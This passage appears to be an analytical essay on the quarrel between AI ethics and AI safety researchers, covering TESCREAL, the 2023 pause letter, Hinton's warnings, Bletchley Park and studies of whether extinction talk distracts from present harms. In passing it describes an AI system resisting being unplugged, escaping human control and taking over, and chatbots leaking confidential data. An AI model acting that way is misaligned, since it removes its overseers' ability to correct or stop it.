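One argument in the paper does not depend on its claims about Huxley. Gebru and Torres argue that engineers make a product safe by deciding what it is for and testing it for that purpose. They say AGI is supposed to do anything a person might ask, so nobody can specify its purpose or design tests that show where people should and should not use it. They call such systems "unscoped" and conclude that attempts to build them are inherently unsafe.

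In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru could audit the face software because each product had a single task with a right answer. A chatbot is much harder to audit when one customer uses it to draft a will, another to identify a mushroom and a third for comfort after a funeral. A tester would need a different set of cases for every use, and customers would invent new uses during testing. A defined scope lets someone find a failure and measure its size, though it does not make a product good.

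Some AI safety researchers accept the premise. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, by a researcher who used to work in engineering, starts from the same rule, that engineers must understand exactly what a thing is supposed to do in every situation they care about. Its example is an AGI whose owner tells it to found a company and run it as Jeff Bezos ran his. Nobody could specify the right behaviour for every situation the AGI would meet, because the owner wants it to handle situations nobody foresaw.

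The implications of this are less clear. People are also unscoped, but a surgeon doesn't have to be tested for every situation in life, because her license lets her operate and not fly a plane. A hospital could likewise test a general model as a triage assistant and ban its staff from using it for anything else. Developers can also test for particular dangers, such as whether a model will help someone make a weapon, without knowing every legitimate use.

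These replies are close to what Gebru and Torres want, but they have limits. A hospital that confines a general model to triage has given it a scope, but the model still has all its other abilities, and an unexpected message from a patient may trigger one. A language model can also behave very differently after a small change in wording, whereas a surgeon's character is more or less the same in and out of the operating theatre. And a test for known dangers doesn't cover the ones that nobody has thought of.

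The argument is strongest against companies that sell one system for every purpose and leave customers to discover where it fails. It is weaker as a proof that no such system could be safe, because it assumes that testing each use is the only way to establish safety. Many AI safety researchers hope to find another way, such as examining a model's internal workings or giving it goals that hold up in unfamiliar situations. If they fail, Gebru and Torres's conclusion follows, and Yudkowsky reached much the same conclusion from his own premises. AI ethics and AI safety researchers could have written a joint paper on this point, but collaboration would have been difficult after Gebru and Torres had described AI safety as an offshoot of eugenics.

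### One name for two opposed camps

Torres divides the TESCREAL movement into "doomers", who think AGI will probably kill everyone, and "accelerationists", who think it probably won't. Torres says both groups hope for a future of digital minds in space and differ mainly in this estimate. Gebru calls the utopia and the apocalypse "two sides of the same coin". The acronym did not include effective accelerationists, a newer movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible, but Gebru and Torres considered adding them. DAIR's web page *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres as saying that effective altruists and effective accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

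Grouping doomers and accelerationists together explains why so many people who feared AGI came to build it. They also hoped for its benefits, and they preferred careful builders to careless ones. The grouping also explains why the two camps hired one another, which would be surprising if they were natural enemies.

The label also obscures disagreements about how likely AGI is to end in disaster, which can matter more than a shared hope for the future. It covers both Yudkowsky, who wants AGI research stopped indefinitely, and Andreessen, who regards stopping it as a kind of killing. Knowing that both are TESCREALists would give a government almost no help in deciding whether to restrict the research.

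Torres and Yudkowsky want the same policy for different reasons. Yudkowsky hopes that humanity will one day build superintelligence safely, while Torres does not want the posthuman future it is meant to bring. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, but criticised Yudkowsky for proposing a treaty that would allow military strikes on countries that broke it, even at the risk of nuclear war. Brennan asks how Torres would enforce a ban without the threat of force. Torres could reply that domestic law and inspections would restrain most companies, but those measures would not stop a determined government.

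The difference between Yudkowsky and Torres would matter a great deal if a pause worked and people had to decide what to do next. Until then, the TESCREAL label obscures what people would do now, because it groups them by the future they hope for and so puts Yudkowsky with Andreessen and against Torres.

### From priorities to motives

Kate Crawford's complaint in 2016 was mainly about priorities, and her examples of present harms would have been just as strong without her remark about affluent white men. The TESCREAL paper instead argued that people who talk about extinction belong to a movement whose history explains why they talk about it. Gebru called the movement a secular religion that suits billionaires because it never tells them to give up their wealth. Her example was Musk, whose company faced a large racial discrimination case over the treatment of its factory workers. She said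 a longtermist would tell him that this was a small concern and that a man of his importance should be thinking about the far future.

Gebru has a point about incentives. People tend to believe ideas that flatter them, so a rich man has a motive to believe that his cleverness can save humanity, although the idea may still be true.

The change is clearest in how Gebru spoke about Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning whom she had known for years and whose brother Samy had been her manager at Google. Bengio had never belonged to any of the seven movements, but in 2023 he began to warn about extinction. Gebru thought a conversation with Max Tegmark, the head of the Future of Life Institute, had changed his mind. She wondered why a scientist would want to believe such a thing, and asked, "Is it because they want to feel super important?" His change of mind looked to her like a conversion,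 whereas a critic still arguing about priorities would have asked what evidence had persuaded him.

The paper also gave AI ethics researchers a reason to distrust offers of help from safety researchers. According to Jaiswal, the paper argues that the language of safety lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while they release unsafe products and avoid responsibility for them. Gebru's example was OpenAI, which announced a large team to keep superintelligence under control while Kenyan workers were filtering ChatGPT's disturbing output. One of them said he had lost his family because of his mental state after five months of this work. To someone who accepts the argument, a safety researcher who offers to support a law on working conditions may be sincere, but may also be making the companies that caused the harm look respectable.

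People the label was applied to also questioned their critics' motives. Sennesh and Hughes called their critics conspiracy theorists. Brennan concludes that Torres's critique comes from "a complete rejection of technological progress", citing premature babies who would die without machines. Torres had written in 2021 that people should slow or completely halt technological innovation. Brennan concedes that Torres may have put this more strongly than Torres believes it, but still judges the whole critique by the strong version. The charge doesn't fit Gebru, who created the label with Torres, because Gebru builds software for a living and runs a research institute. Brennan also gives two different accounts of the quarrel, first saying that Torres and longtermists really disagree about facts, such as how soon AI might become dangerous, and later that they disagree "entirely and exclusively about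 what the utopia ought to look like". The second account is closer to what Gebru and Torres say themselves, and forecasts about AI could not settle a disagreement of that kind.

Torres was still applying the label in November 2026. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres complains that journalists keep giving a platform to members of the TESCREAL movement, and names Bostrom, Daniel Kokotajlo, Nate Soares and Jacob Coxon. Soares campaigns for a worldwide halt to superintelligence development. Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September with a similar complaint about both Anthropic and OpenAI.

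## The pause letter, the extinction statement and the UK summit of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Over the next eight months the two communities took their quarrel to newspaper readers and governments, largely through open letters.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every important developer, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside experts would check that developers followed them. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder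 Steve Wozniak.

The letter asked whether people should build minds that might replace them, but also whether they should let machines fill public debate with propaganda and take over satisfying jobs. It called for new regulators, independent audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and marks to identify synthetic text and images. Many AI ethics researchers also wanted these measures.

The pause letter's opening sentence warned that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". A note listed 12 works as evidence in alphabetical order, beginning with *Stochastic Parrots* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

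### The reply from the Stochastic Parrots authors

Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major answered the letter on 31 March in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with several of its recommendations, including marking synthetic media, and noted that they had proposed some of them in 2021. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They also objected to the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds", which they considered imaginary.

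They blamed longtermism for this emphasis. In a passage that Axbom (2023) quotes, they wrote that they were not surprised to see such a letter from a longtermist organisation, but were dismayed by how many computing professionals had signed it.

The authors listed the dangers they thought mattered more, as reproduced in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data to make products that enriched a few firms. They also warned that synthetic media were reinforcing oppression and making information harder to trust, and that power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions, and rejected the idea that society had to adapt to whatever the laboratories built. They wrote that the race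 to build larger models was "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run", because companies had chosen it for profit.

The Future of Life Institute's letter had also complained about the race, and about leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". The two groups differed more over what a pause would achieve. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) said the pause would not affect systems already on the market, so a worker in Kenya who filtered violent text for ChatGPT would have kept doing that work for the same pay. A parliament could have passed both a pause and stricter labour rules. The labour rules would have helped that worker, but they would not have stopped a company that paid its staff well from training a model it could not control.

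Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended the citation in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying that citing people meant only that they endorsed the sentence in question, not the whole letter. But the note was attached to a sentence about systems with "human-competitive intelligence", and the paper had argued that language models put words together without understanding them. His answer would have been a good one if the note had been attached to the recommendation on synthetic media. The paper did treat language models as dangerous, but partly because people mistook them for something intelligent.

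Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, also objected to the use of her work. She fits neither community neatly. In 2022 she had co-written a paper arguing that AI already in use could worsen existential risks by affecting people's decisions about climate change and nuclear war. She told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to do this. She also called it "pretty rich" for Musk to sign a warning about propaganda. Misinformation had reportedly increased on Twitter after he bought it, and the company's planned charges for data were already hampering her laboratory's research on the subject.

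Some critics suspected Musk of using the letter to hold back OpenAI, which he had co-founded and left on bad terms. Tegmark called this "quite hilarious" and said Musk had no part in drafting the letter. Musk's foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, much less than the cryptocurrency it was given that year.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's criticism

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, criticized the letter in more detail in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil. They agreed that misinformation, work and safety were three of the main areas of risk from AI, but argued that in each case the letter described a speculative version of the problem and overlooked one that was already hurting people.

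| The letter's worry | Why they thought it was speculative | What worried them more |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will flood public debate with propaganda. | Spreading disinformation is harder than writing it. Free models that could write it had existed for some time, and nobody had put them to prominent use. | People rely on false answers. The news site CNET drafted 77 articles of financial advice with an automated tool and later found errors in 41. |
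| Machines will take all the jobs. | A high score on an exam designed for people shows little about how useful a model is at work. | Companies use artists' pictures without paying for them. Workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour. |
| Nonhuman minds may replace people. | Such fears come from science fiction and have drawn resources away from urgent problems. | Users had made almost every chatbot leak confidential details. Hackers could do more damage once chatbots can read private data and act on it. |

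Kapoor and Narayanan also thought a pause would fail. People can stop the spread of nuclear weapons because they are expensive and hard to build, but language models were getting cheaper every month. A compressed Meta model in the same class as GPT-3 could already run on a 2020 laptop. They preferred to regulate each use of a model through product safety and consumer protection law, with different rules for a search engine and a medical assistant.

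The laptop example doesn't quite apply to the institute's proposal, which covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, and very few companies could train those. Falling costs would still have limited how long any pause could last. Six months is also a short time to write safety rules for a technology nobody fully understands.

Kapoor and Narayanan had good reason to say that exam results exaggerated what GPT-4 could do. They were less successful in predicting the technology's progress. They dismissed moratoriums as a response to "fever dreams about AGI", but by 2026 AI was solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The case for consumer protection does not depend on that forecast, since CNET's readers needed correct financial advice however capable later models became.

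### Why people signed

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told Reuters it was sensible to prepare for events that seem unlikely but would be devastating. Tegmark said people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

In interviews and questionnaires, 37 signatories explained why they had signed the letter. Many had neither expected nor wanted a pause, and extinction was not their main concern. They thought companies were releasing poorly understood systems too fast, and they hoped to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down and governments a reason to act. Their worries included convincing falsehoods, sudden job losses and the power of a small group of similar designers over users everywhere. Some mentioned abusive conditions for the people who label training data.

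Gebru and her co-authors could have written much of that list. They had objected to the reasoning of the institute that wrote the letter, but people could sign it without sharing that reasoning. Bristow and colleagues later began their account of the whole conflict with this exchange. They thought it perhaps counter-intuitive that a warning about AI drew such heartfelt criticism from other people trying to limit its harms.

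### Geoffrey Hinton and the earlier warnings

In early May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began to warn that AI might become more intelligent than people and take control from them. He did not support the Future of Life Institute's proposed pause. Fortune (2023) reported that he called a pause "utterly unrealistic", though he considered AI an existential risk close enough to need a lot of resources immediately.

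When a CNN interviewer asked Hinton about Gebru's criticisms, he said that she and her colleagues had "rather different concerns" from his. He thought it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company. He added that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines that outsmart people and take over (West Hawaii Today, 2023).

Hinton's last remark is hard to dispute if taken literally, because Gebru had never claimed that biased software would cause human extinction. But he was answering a question about colleagues who had lost their jobs, and many people thought he was ranking those colleagues' concerns below his own. His comment about leaving first made this worse, because Gebru had raised her concerns while she still worked at Google, and Google had chosen when she left.

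Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, gave the sharpest response in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She had organised Google employees against Project Maven, a contract to build image recognition for American military drones. She says Google forced her out in 2019, while the company says she chose to leave. By 2023 she was president of the foundation behind Signal, a private messaging service.

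Whittaker called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour". She had not seen him at any of the employees' protests, and he had not spoken up when Google began to retaliate. She argued that senior people who stay silent at such times tacitly accept a workplace that punishes anyone who raises concerns. Fortune (2023) reported that Mitchell was also upset that Hinton had said nothing during a decade of influence at Google, especially after the company dismissed Gebru.

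Whittaker was stunned that anyone could deny the word "existential" to harms that fell most heavily on black people, women, disabled people and workers without secure jobs. She took Hinton's remark to mean "Those aren't existential to me", and thought that Hinton, as a rich man, had noticed the one danger that might affect him.

Her answer to the danger itself was weaker. She said there was no evidence that large models had a "spark of consciousness", and that people could still unplug the servers. But Hinton's fear does not depend on machines being conscious. A system that pursues its goal and anticipates what people will do could be dangerous either way, and like the coffee robot, it would have a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it.

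But Whittaker's complaint about Google should have worried Hinton, given his own concerns. If a laboratory ever builds a system that might escape control, its engineers will probably be the first to notice. They are more likely to speak up if they have seen colleagues do so and keep their jobs. Whittaker wanted employees to go further and refuse together to do dangerous work, which they cannot do once they have resigned.

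On 8 May, 16 women and non-binary people who worked on technology around the world responded in Free Press' *Open letter to News Media and Policy Makers* (2023). They included Gebru and Safiya Noble, who wrote *Algorithms of Oppression*. The signatories wrote that women and non-binary people from the "global majority", meaning people who are not white, had raised the alarm for years at great personal risk, and that some had gone into exile. Officials had treated their concerns as negligible, while politicians and technology executives were asking Hinton for meetings within a week of his resignation.

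The signatories rejected the premise that "only wealthy white men" could decide what counted as an existential threat. They argued that a refugee who lost the right to asylum because of racist border technology faced an existential threat, as did a person cut off from essential financial services by biased software. They asked journalists and policymakers to consult a wider range of experts and, above all, the communities that technology had harmed.

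Some people had listened to the earlier warnings, and Gebru's dismissal made news around the world. The complaint that nobody listened is fairer when applied to people in power. In the week of Hinton's resignation, the White House invited the heads of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss AI's risks with Vice President Kamala Harris. Hinton's sex and race may have helped him get a hearing, as Whittaker suggested, but he was also warning about methods he had helped invent, and that alone would attract attention.

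### A statement of one sentence

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed, including Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

The signatories did not all agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Hendrycks said he had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because it would have diluted the message.

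Leaving out the remedies made it easier to gather signatures, but it also removed what AI ethics researchers had liked in the pause letter. The new statement did not mention audits, liability or synthetic media, and it included no specific demands on companies. The pause would have stopped OpenAI from training its next model, whereas Altman could sign the statement and continue that work. Bristow and colleagues point out that talk of extinction can benefit companies like his even if the risk is real, because it makes their products seem powerful and draws attention away from disputes about copyright and surveillance.

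An executive who benefits from a warning may still believe it, and many signatories had no AI product to sell. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Statement on AI extinction* was heartened that the signatories included the philosopher David Chalmers, the Taiwanese politician Audrey Tang and Bill McKibben, who had campaigned on climate change for decades. McKibben's signature is hard to reconcile with the argument that people worry about extinction because they care too little about climate change.

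Narayanan replied on the same day, this time with the philosopher Seth Lazar and Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), they argued that the history of technology suggests the greatest risks come from the people who control it. Someone could accept this and still sign the statement, since a company with too much power may also build a machine it cannot control.

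### Nature's editorial and a reply from Cambridge

On 29 June the editors of the scientific journal *Nature* took the critics' side in an editorial headlined *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. They wrote that oil and tobacco executives do not usually talk about how deadly their products could be, and compared the talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand.

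The editors objected that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which attracts investment, weakens the case for regulation and may lead to an arms race. Their other main objection was that the idea lets executives and technologists who resemble one another dominate the debate. They wanted technology companies to give independent regulators full test data before releasing a product, as drug companies do with clinical trial results.

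Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, called the editorial irresponsible. Matthew Connelly was the director of CSER, and Huw Price had been its academic director. They thought it absurd to assume that people could not worry about both kinds of risk. They also mentioned ways the two are connected, such as how addictive software damages people's mental health and so makes every other threat harder to deal with.

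Their main argument was that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A hospital, for example, gives heart tests to many healthy people with mild chest pain, because sending home one patient who is having a heart attack would be much worse than running unnecessary tests.

Price and Connelly suggested commercial aviation as a rough standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. They argued that the acceptable risk of AI destroying humanity should be no higher than this. *Nature*'s editors could not know that the actual risk was so low.

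This is a strong reply to anyone who treats extinction as a fantasy. It does less to answer the editors' first objection, that the warnings themselves do damage. An unnecessary heart test takes an hour of a healthy patient's time, but if warnings about superintelligence persuade governments to race for it, a false alarm would do far more harm and might even help cause the disaster. To answer that objection, Price and Connelly would have needed to show that the warnings slow the race down.

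They also told the story of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who argued in 1986 that it was too cold to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. His managers overruled him, and the shuttle exploded with seven people on board. Price and Connelly, who were thinking of scientists who warn of extinction, concluded that institutions should listen to experts whose message is unwelcome and ignore attacks on their motives. The story fits Gebru and Mitchell at least as well, since their employer had overruled them and then removed them. Each community could see its own members in Boisjoly, so *Nature*'s readers could not use his example to decide which experts to believe.

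### Who owns the word "safety"

That July, Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House's science office, published "AI safety on whose terms?" in the journal *Science*. They argued that AI safety's narrow technical approach was inadequate, but they did not attack AI safety itself. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that they wanted more "sociotechnical" work, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it.

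Suppose a welfare office tests a model and finds that it decides 99 percent of claims correctly. A technical researcher would try to reduce the remaining 1 percent. A sociotechnical researcher would also ask what happens to a mother whose claim the model wrongly refuses, and whether the office has dismissed the clerks who could have corrected the mistake. The same questions matter for more extreme dangers. A human override offers little protection if there are too few staff to use it, or if they are too frightened of their managers to do so. Raji and Dobbe had found a similar problem in the Uber crash.

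Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a meeting that Lazar helped to organise in November 2023. The meeting brought together AI safety researchers and people who studied fairness, accountability and transparency to discuss how to reduce both present and future harms. Lazar had criticised the extinction statement in May, but he was willing to work with people who shared its concerns.

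Harding and Kirk-Giannini later also wanted to broaden the term "AI safety". They argued that researchers should judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, without drawing arbitrary lines between subjects. A broader definition would entitle someone who studies biased hiring software to call that work safety research, and perhaps to apply for safety funding, but it would not settle how much of the funding she should get.

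### The summit at Bletchley Park

In June, the British government announced that it would host the first large international summit on AI safety, citing the existential danger. The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Its subject was "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general systems, such as those behind ChatGPT. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative, said that only 100 people could attend because the venue was small, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*.

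On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling the summit "a missed opportunity". Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress, which represents British unions, and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights (*AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, 2023). The signatories said the government had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI, while a few companies tried to shape the rules.

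UNI Global Union, an international federation that also signed, quotes the signatories' central complaint that the summit was "a closed-door event, overly focused on speculation" about the remote existential risks of systems built by those same companies. In Amnesty International's *Global UK artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023), Damini Satija, who led the organisation's work on algorithms, similarly said that "speculative discourses on 'existential threats'" should not lead the summit.

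The letter's objection to the guest list is easier to defend than its objection to the subject. A government might reasonably hold a meeting on frontier systems alone, just as it might hold one on nuclear reactors without discussing coal mines. But that would not justify hearing so much from the companies that build these systems and so little from unions. The small venue was a poor excuse for this imbalance, because the government had chosen it.

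Some campaigners were cooperating by then. A week before the summit, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation that began by opposing biased algorithms, published a joint letter in favour of licensing AI. They asked for three US policies to address both present harms and emerging threats.

Harris made the same connection on the first day of the summit, in a speech at the American embassy in London. *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023) begins with cyberattacks and biological weapons made with the help of AI. She said these required global action and were often called "existential threats" because they could endanger humanity's existence. She then said that other threats, already causing harm, "also feel existential" to many people.

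She asked whether it was not existential for an elderly man when a faulty algorithm throws him off his healthcare plan, or for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs. She asked the same about the family of a young father imprisoned because biased face recognition misidentified him, and about democracy when a flood of false information leaves people unable to tell fact from fiction. Misidentification by face recognition had worried Buolamwini and Gebru in 2018.

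This was close to the argument that Whittaker and the signatories of the May letter had made against Hinton. But Harris included the larger danger in her definition of AI safety, which covered "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and vulnerable groups. She also said that some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing when governments fail to regulate them, which AI ethics researchers had been saying since Google dismissed Gebru.

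Harris's speech gave both communities a place in American policy. Both of her examples of a threat to humanity involved people misusing AI. AI safety researchers might have noticed that she did not mention a machine escaping human control, the danger Hinton had quit his job to talk about.

Using "existential" for both meanings also makes them harder to tell apart. A wrongful conviction can destroy a man's life, and the word conveys how serious that is for him. But a government dividing a budget between police software and biological weapons still has to distinguish a danger to one family from a danger to everyone, and it will need another word to do that if "existential" covers both.

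Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, worried about the other disputed word, "safety". Brian Chen was policy director of Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's effects on society. He noted that many people had applauded Harris for talking about current harms, but that her speech still "firmly anchored policymaking to 'safe AI'". In it she also announced a US AI Safety Institute, which would write standards for testing whether models were safe for the public to use. Such tests could show whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, but not whether an insurer would use the model to drop an elderly customer, or whether he could appeal. For cases like his, Harris pointed to existing consumer protection law and asked Congress to pass more.

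## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

Kate Crawford made the distraction claim in 2016. In 2023 Deborah Raji, Meredith Whittaker, the editors of *Nature* and many others made it again, usually without evidence. Four AI researchers, among them Blake Richards and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, at least explained how distraction might work. They wrote that people and institutions have finite attention, and that people take cues from one another about what deserves it. If ministers and newspapers talk about extinction, others will too, and another issue will get less attention. That issue need not be biased software, since the four researchers were also worried about climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

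The claim comes in three versions, which need different evidence:

- **Public concern.** People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms. An experiment can test this by comparing people who have just read about extinction with people who have not.
- **Money and talent.** Donors and researchers who would have worked on present harms work on extinction instead. Grants or careers that moved from one to the other would confirm it. Growing budgets for AI ethics would count against it, though not decisively, because they might otherwise have grown faster.
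- **Law.** Lawmakers who worry about extinction write rules that suit large companies and neglect present harms. A draft law that lost its protections against discrimination as it gained sections on catastrophe would be good evidence for this. A law that gained both would be evidence against it.

One version can be true while another is false. A government could neglect discrimination even if every voter worried about it.

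### Public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first version in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The February 2024 experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

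Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Another read about immediate risks, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

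The table shows how much the catastrophic headlines changed people's ratings. The figure in brackets is roughly the probability that chance alone would produce a change this large, corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (under 0.01) | not asked | +0.25 (0.01) |
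| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not generally make people take immediate harms less seriously, and in Study 1 they also made people think AI was more capable of causing those harms. In Study 3, people in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

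Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 looks like distraction, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. In Study 3, the researchers asked more people the same question and found no fall. The figures from Study 3 imply that a drop of more than about 0.2 points out of ten is unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi call the evidence on this point mixed, so the title of their article is more definite than their data justify. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, where she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

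She was not trying to help the AI safety community. On social media she contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, expresses annoyance at the phrase but accepts the finding, and points out that any bias on her part would have favoured the opposite result.

More fundamentally, the design did not make participants choose between dangers. They could give every danger a ten, but newspapers have limited space and parliamentary committees have limited time. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. By 2024 even the control group had lived through a year of news about extinction. If that news had already dulled concern about discrimination, it would have done so in all four groups, and comparing them would not reveal it.

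The experiments also cannot show what journalists and legislators do. If an editor drops an article about faulty welfare software to run an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, her readers do not become less worried about the software, because they never hear of it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise concludes that the finding leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation.

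No independent team seems to have repeated the experiments. In a survey of only 82 people, done for a course on AI safety, those who answered questions about safety first were no less concerned about bias, and they supported policies against it slightly more. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, extinction attracts less public attention than those subjects do. The first version of the claim is probably false, at least for ordinary readers over a short time.

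### Newspapers, searches and grants

Swedish newspaper editors did not neglect present harms in 2023. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, read 74 opinion articles about AI that leading Swedish newspapers published between 2000 and October 2023. Of these, 31 were mainly about concrete risks in the present or near future and 11 were mainly about hypothetical or existential ones. The rest did not argue about risk. Both kinds of warning became more common after ChatGPT was released, but warnings about concrete risks increased more.

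No politician or charity in the sample wrote about long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles on it. Another article in the sample made the distraction claim itself, arguing that scaremongering about AI hid the real problems. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, had co-written it, and a colleague classified it for her. Sweden is a small country, and its opinion pages may not resemble its news pages.

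According to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), coverage of AI also grew so much after ChatGPT's release that almost any subject connected with AI probably got more of it. There could therefore have been more articles about biased software than in 2021, even if they made up a smaller share of the news about AI.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) relies partly on a comparison that Erich Grunewald made in late 2023. Grunewald, who works on AI governance and places himself closer to the safety side, looked for signs that present harms had lost attention or money after that spring's warnings. He measured changes in Google searches in standard deviations, a unit based on how much a quantity normally varies. Searches rose by 1.0 for "AI ethics", 0.9 for the AI Now Institute and 0.6 for Whittaker, and hardly changed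 for Gebru. Whittaker, Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan all gained Twitter followers faster around the time that extinction was in the news.

ChatGPT could explain most of this, because it made people curious about everything to do with AI. Grunewald tried to remove its influence with a statistical model in which general interest in AI affects interest in both extinction and present harms. After that adjustment, greater interest in extinction was associated with more searches for Bender and for Joy Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, but with fewer searches for copyright and slightly fewer for AI ethics. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

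The model gives the right answer only if nothing else affects both kinds of interest, and Grunewald admitted that something probably does. A public quarrel is an obvious candidate. People may have looked Bender up because she was arguing with people who warned of extinction, and such searches do little for the causes she cares about.

His evidence on money is easier to follow. In August 2023, after extinction had become front-page news, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year as its previous grant. Gebru's institute, DAIR, received $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. But foundations take months to decide on grants, so these decisions may have been underway before the news coverage, and two recipients don't show how funding changed across the field. Ford might also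 have given more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

The second version is therefore weak as a claim about donations, especially because the largest AI safety donor would probably otherwise have spent its money on causes such as fighting malaria. It is more plausible as a claim about talent, but nobody has tested that.

Grunewald came to think that the argument about distraction drew attention from a more important question, which is how likely AI is to kill everyone. If it might well do so, the danger deserves attention even if other causes get less. A negligible chance would deserve none, even if other causes lost nothing. He is right that the size of the risk matters most, but legislators who don't know how large it is still have to decide how to divide their time between extinction and present harms.

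### Two laws

By the autumn of 2023, politicians were discussing extinction in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament, according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial. If this talk had drawn attention from present harms, the effect should be visible in the two most important Western measures on AI of the period, President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 and the EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament passed in March 2024.

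| Measure | Provisions on present harms | Provisions on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Guidance against discrimination in hiring, housing, courts and welfare benefits. Work on privacy, fraud, job losses and the labelling of synthetic media. | Developers must report safety tests of the largest models. Federally funded laboratories must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. |
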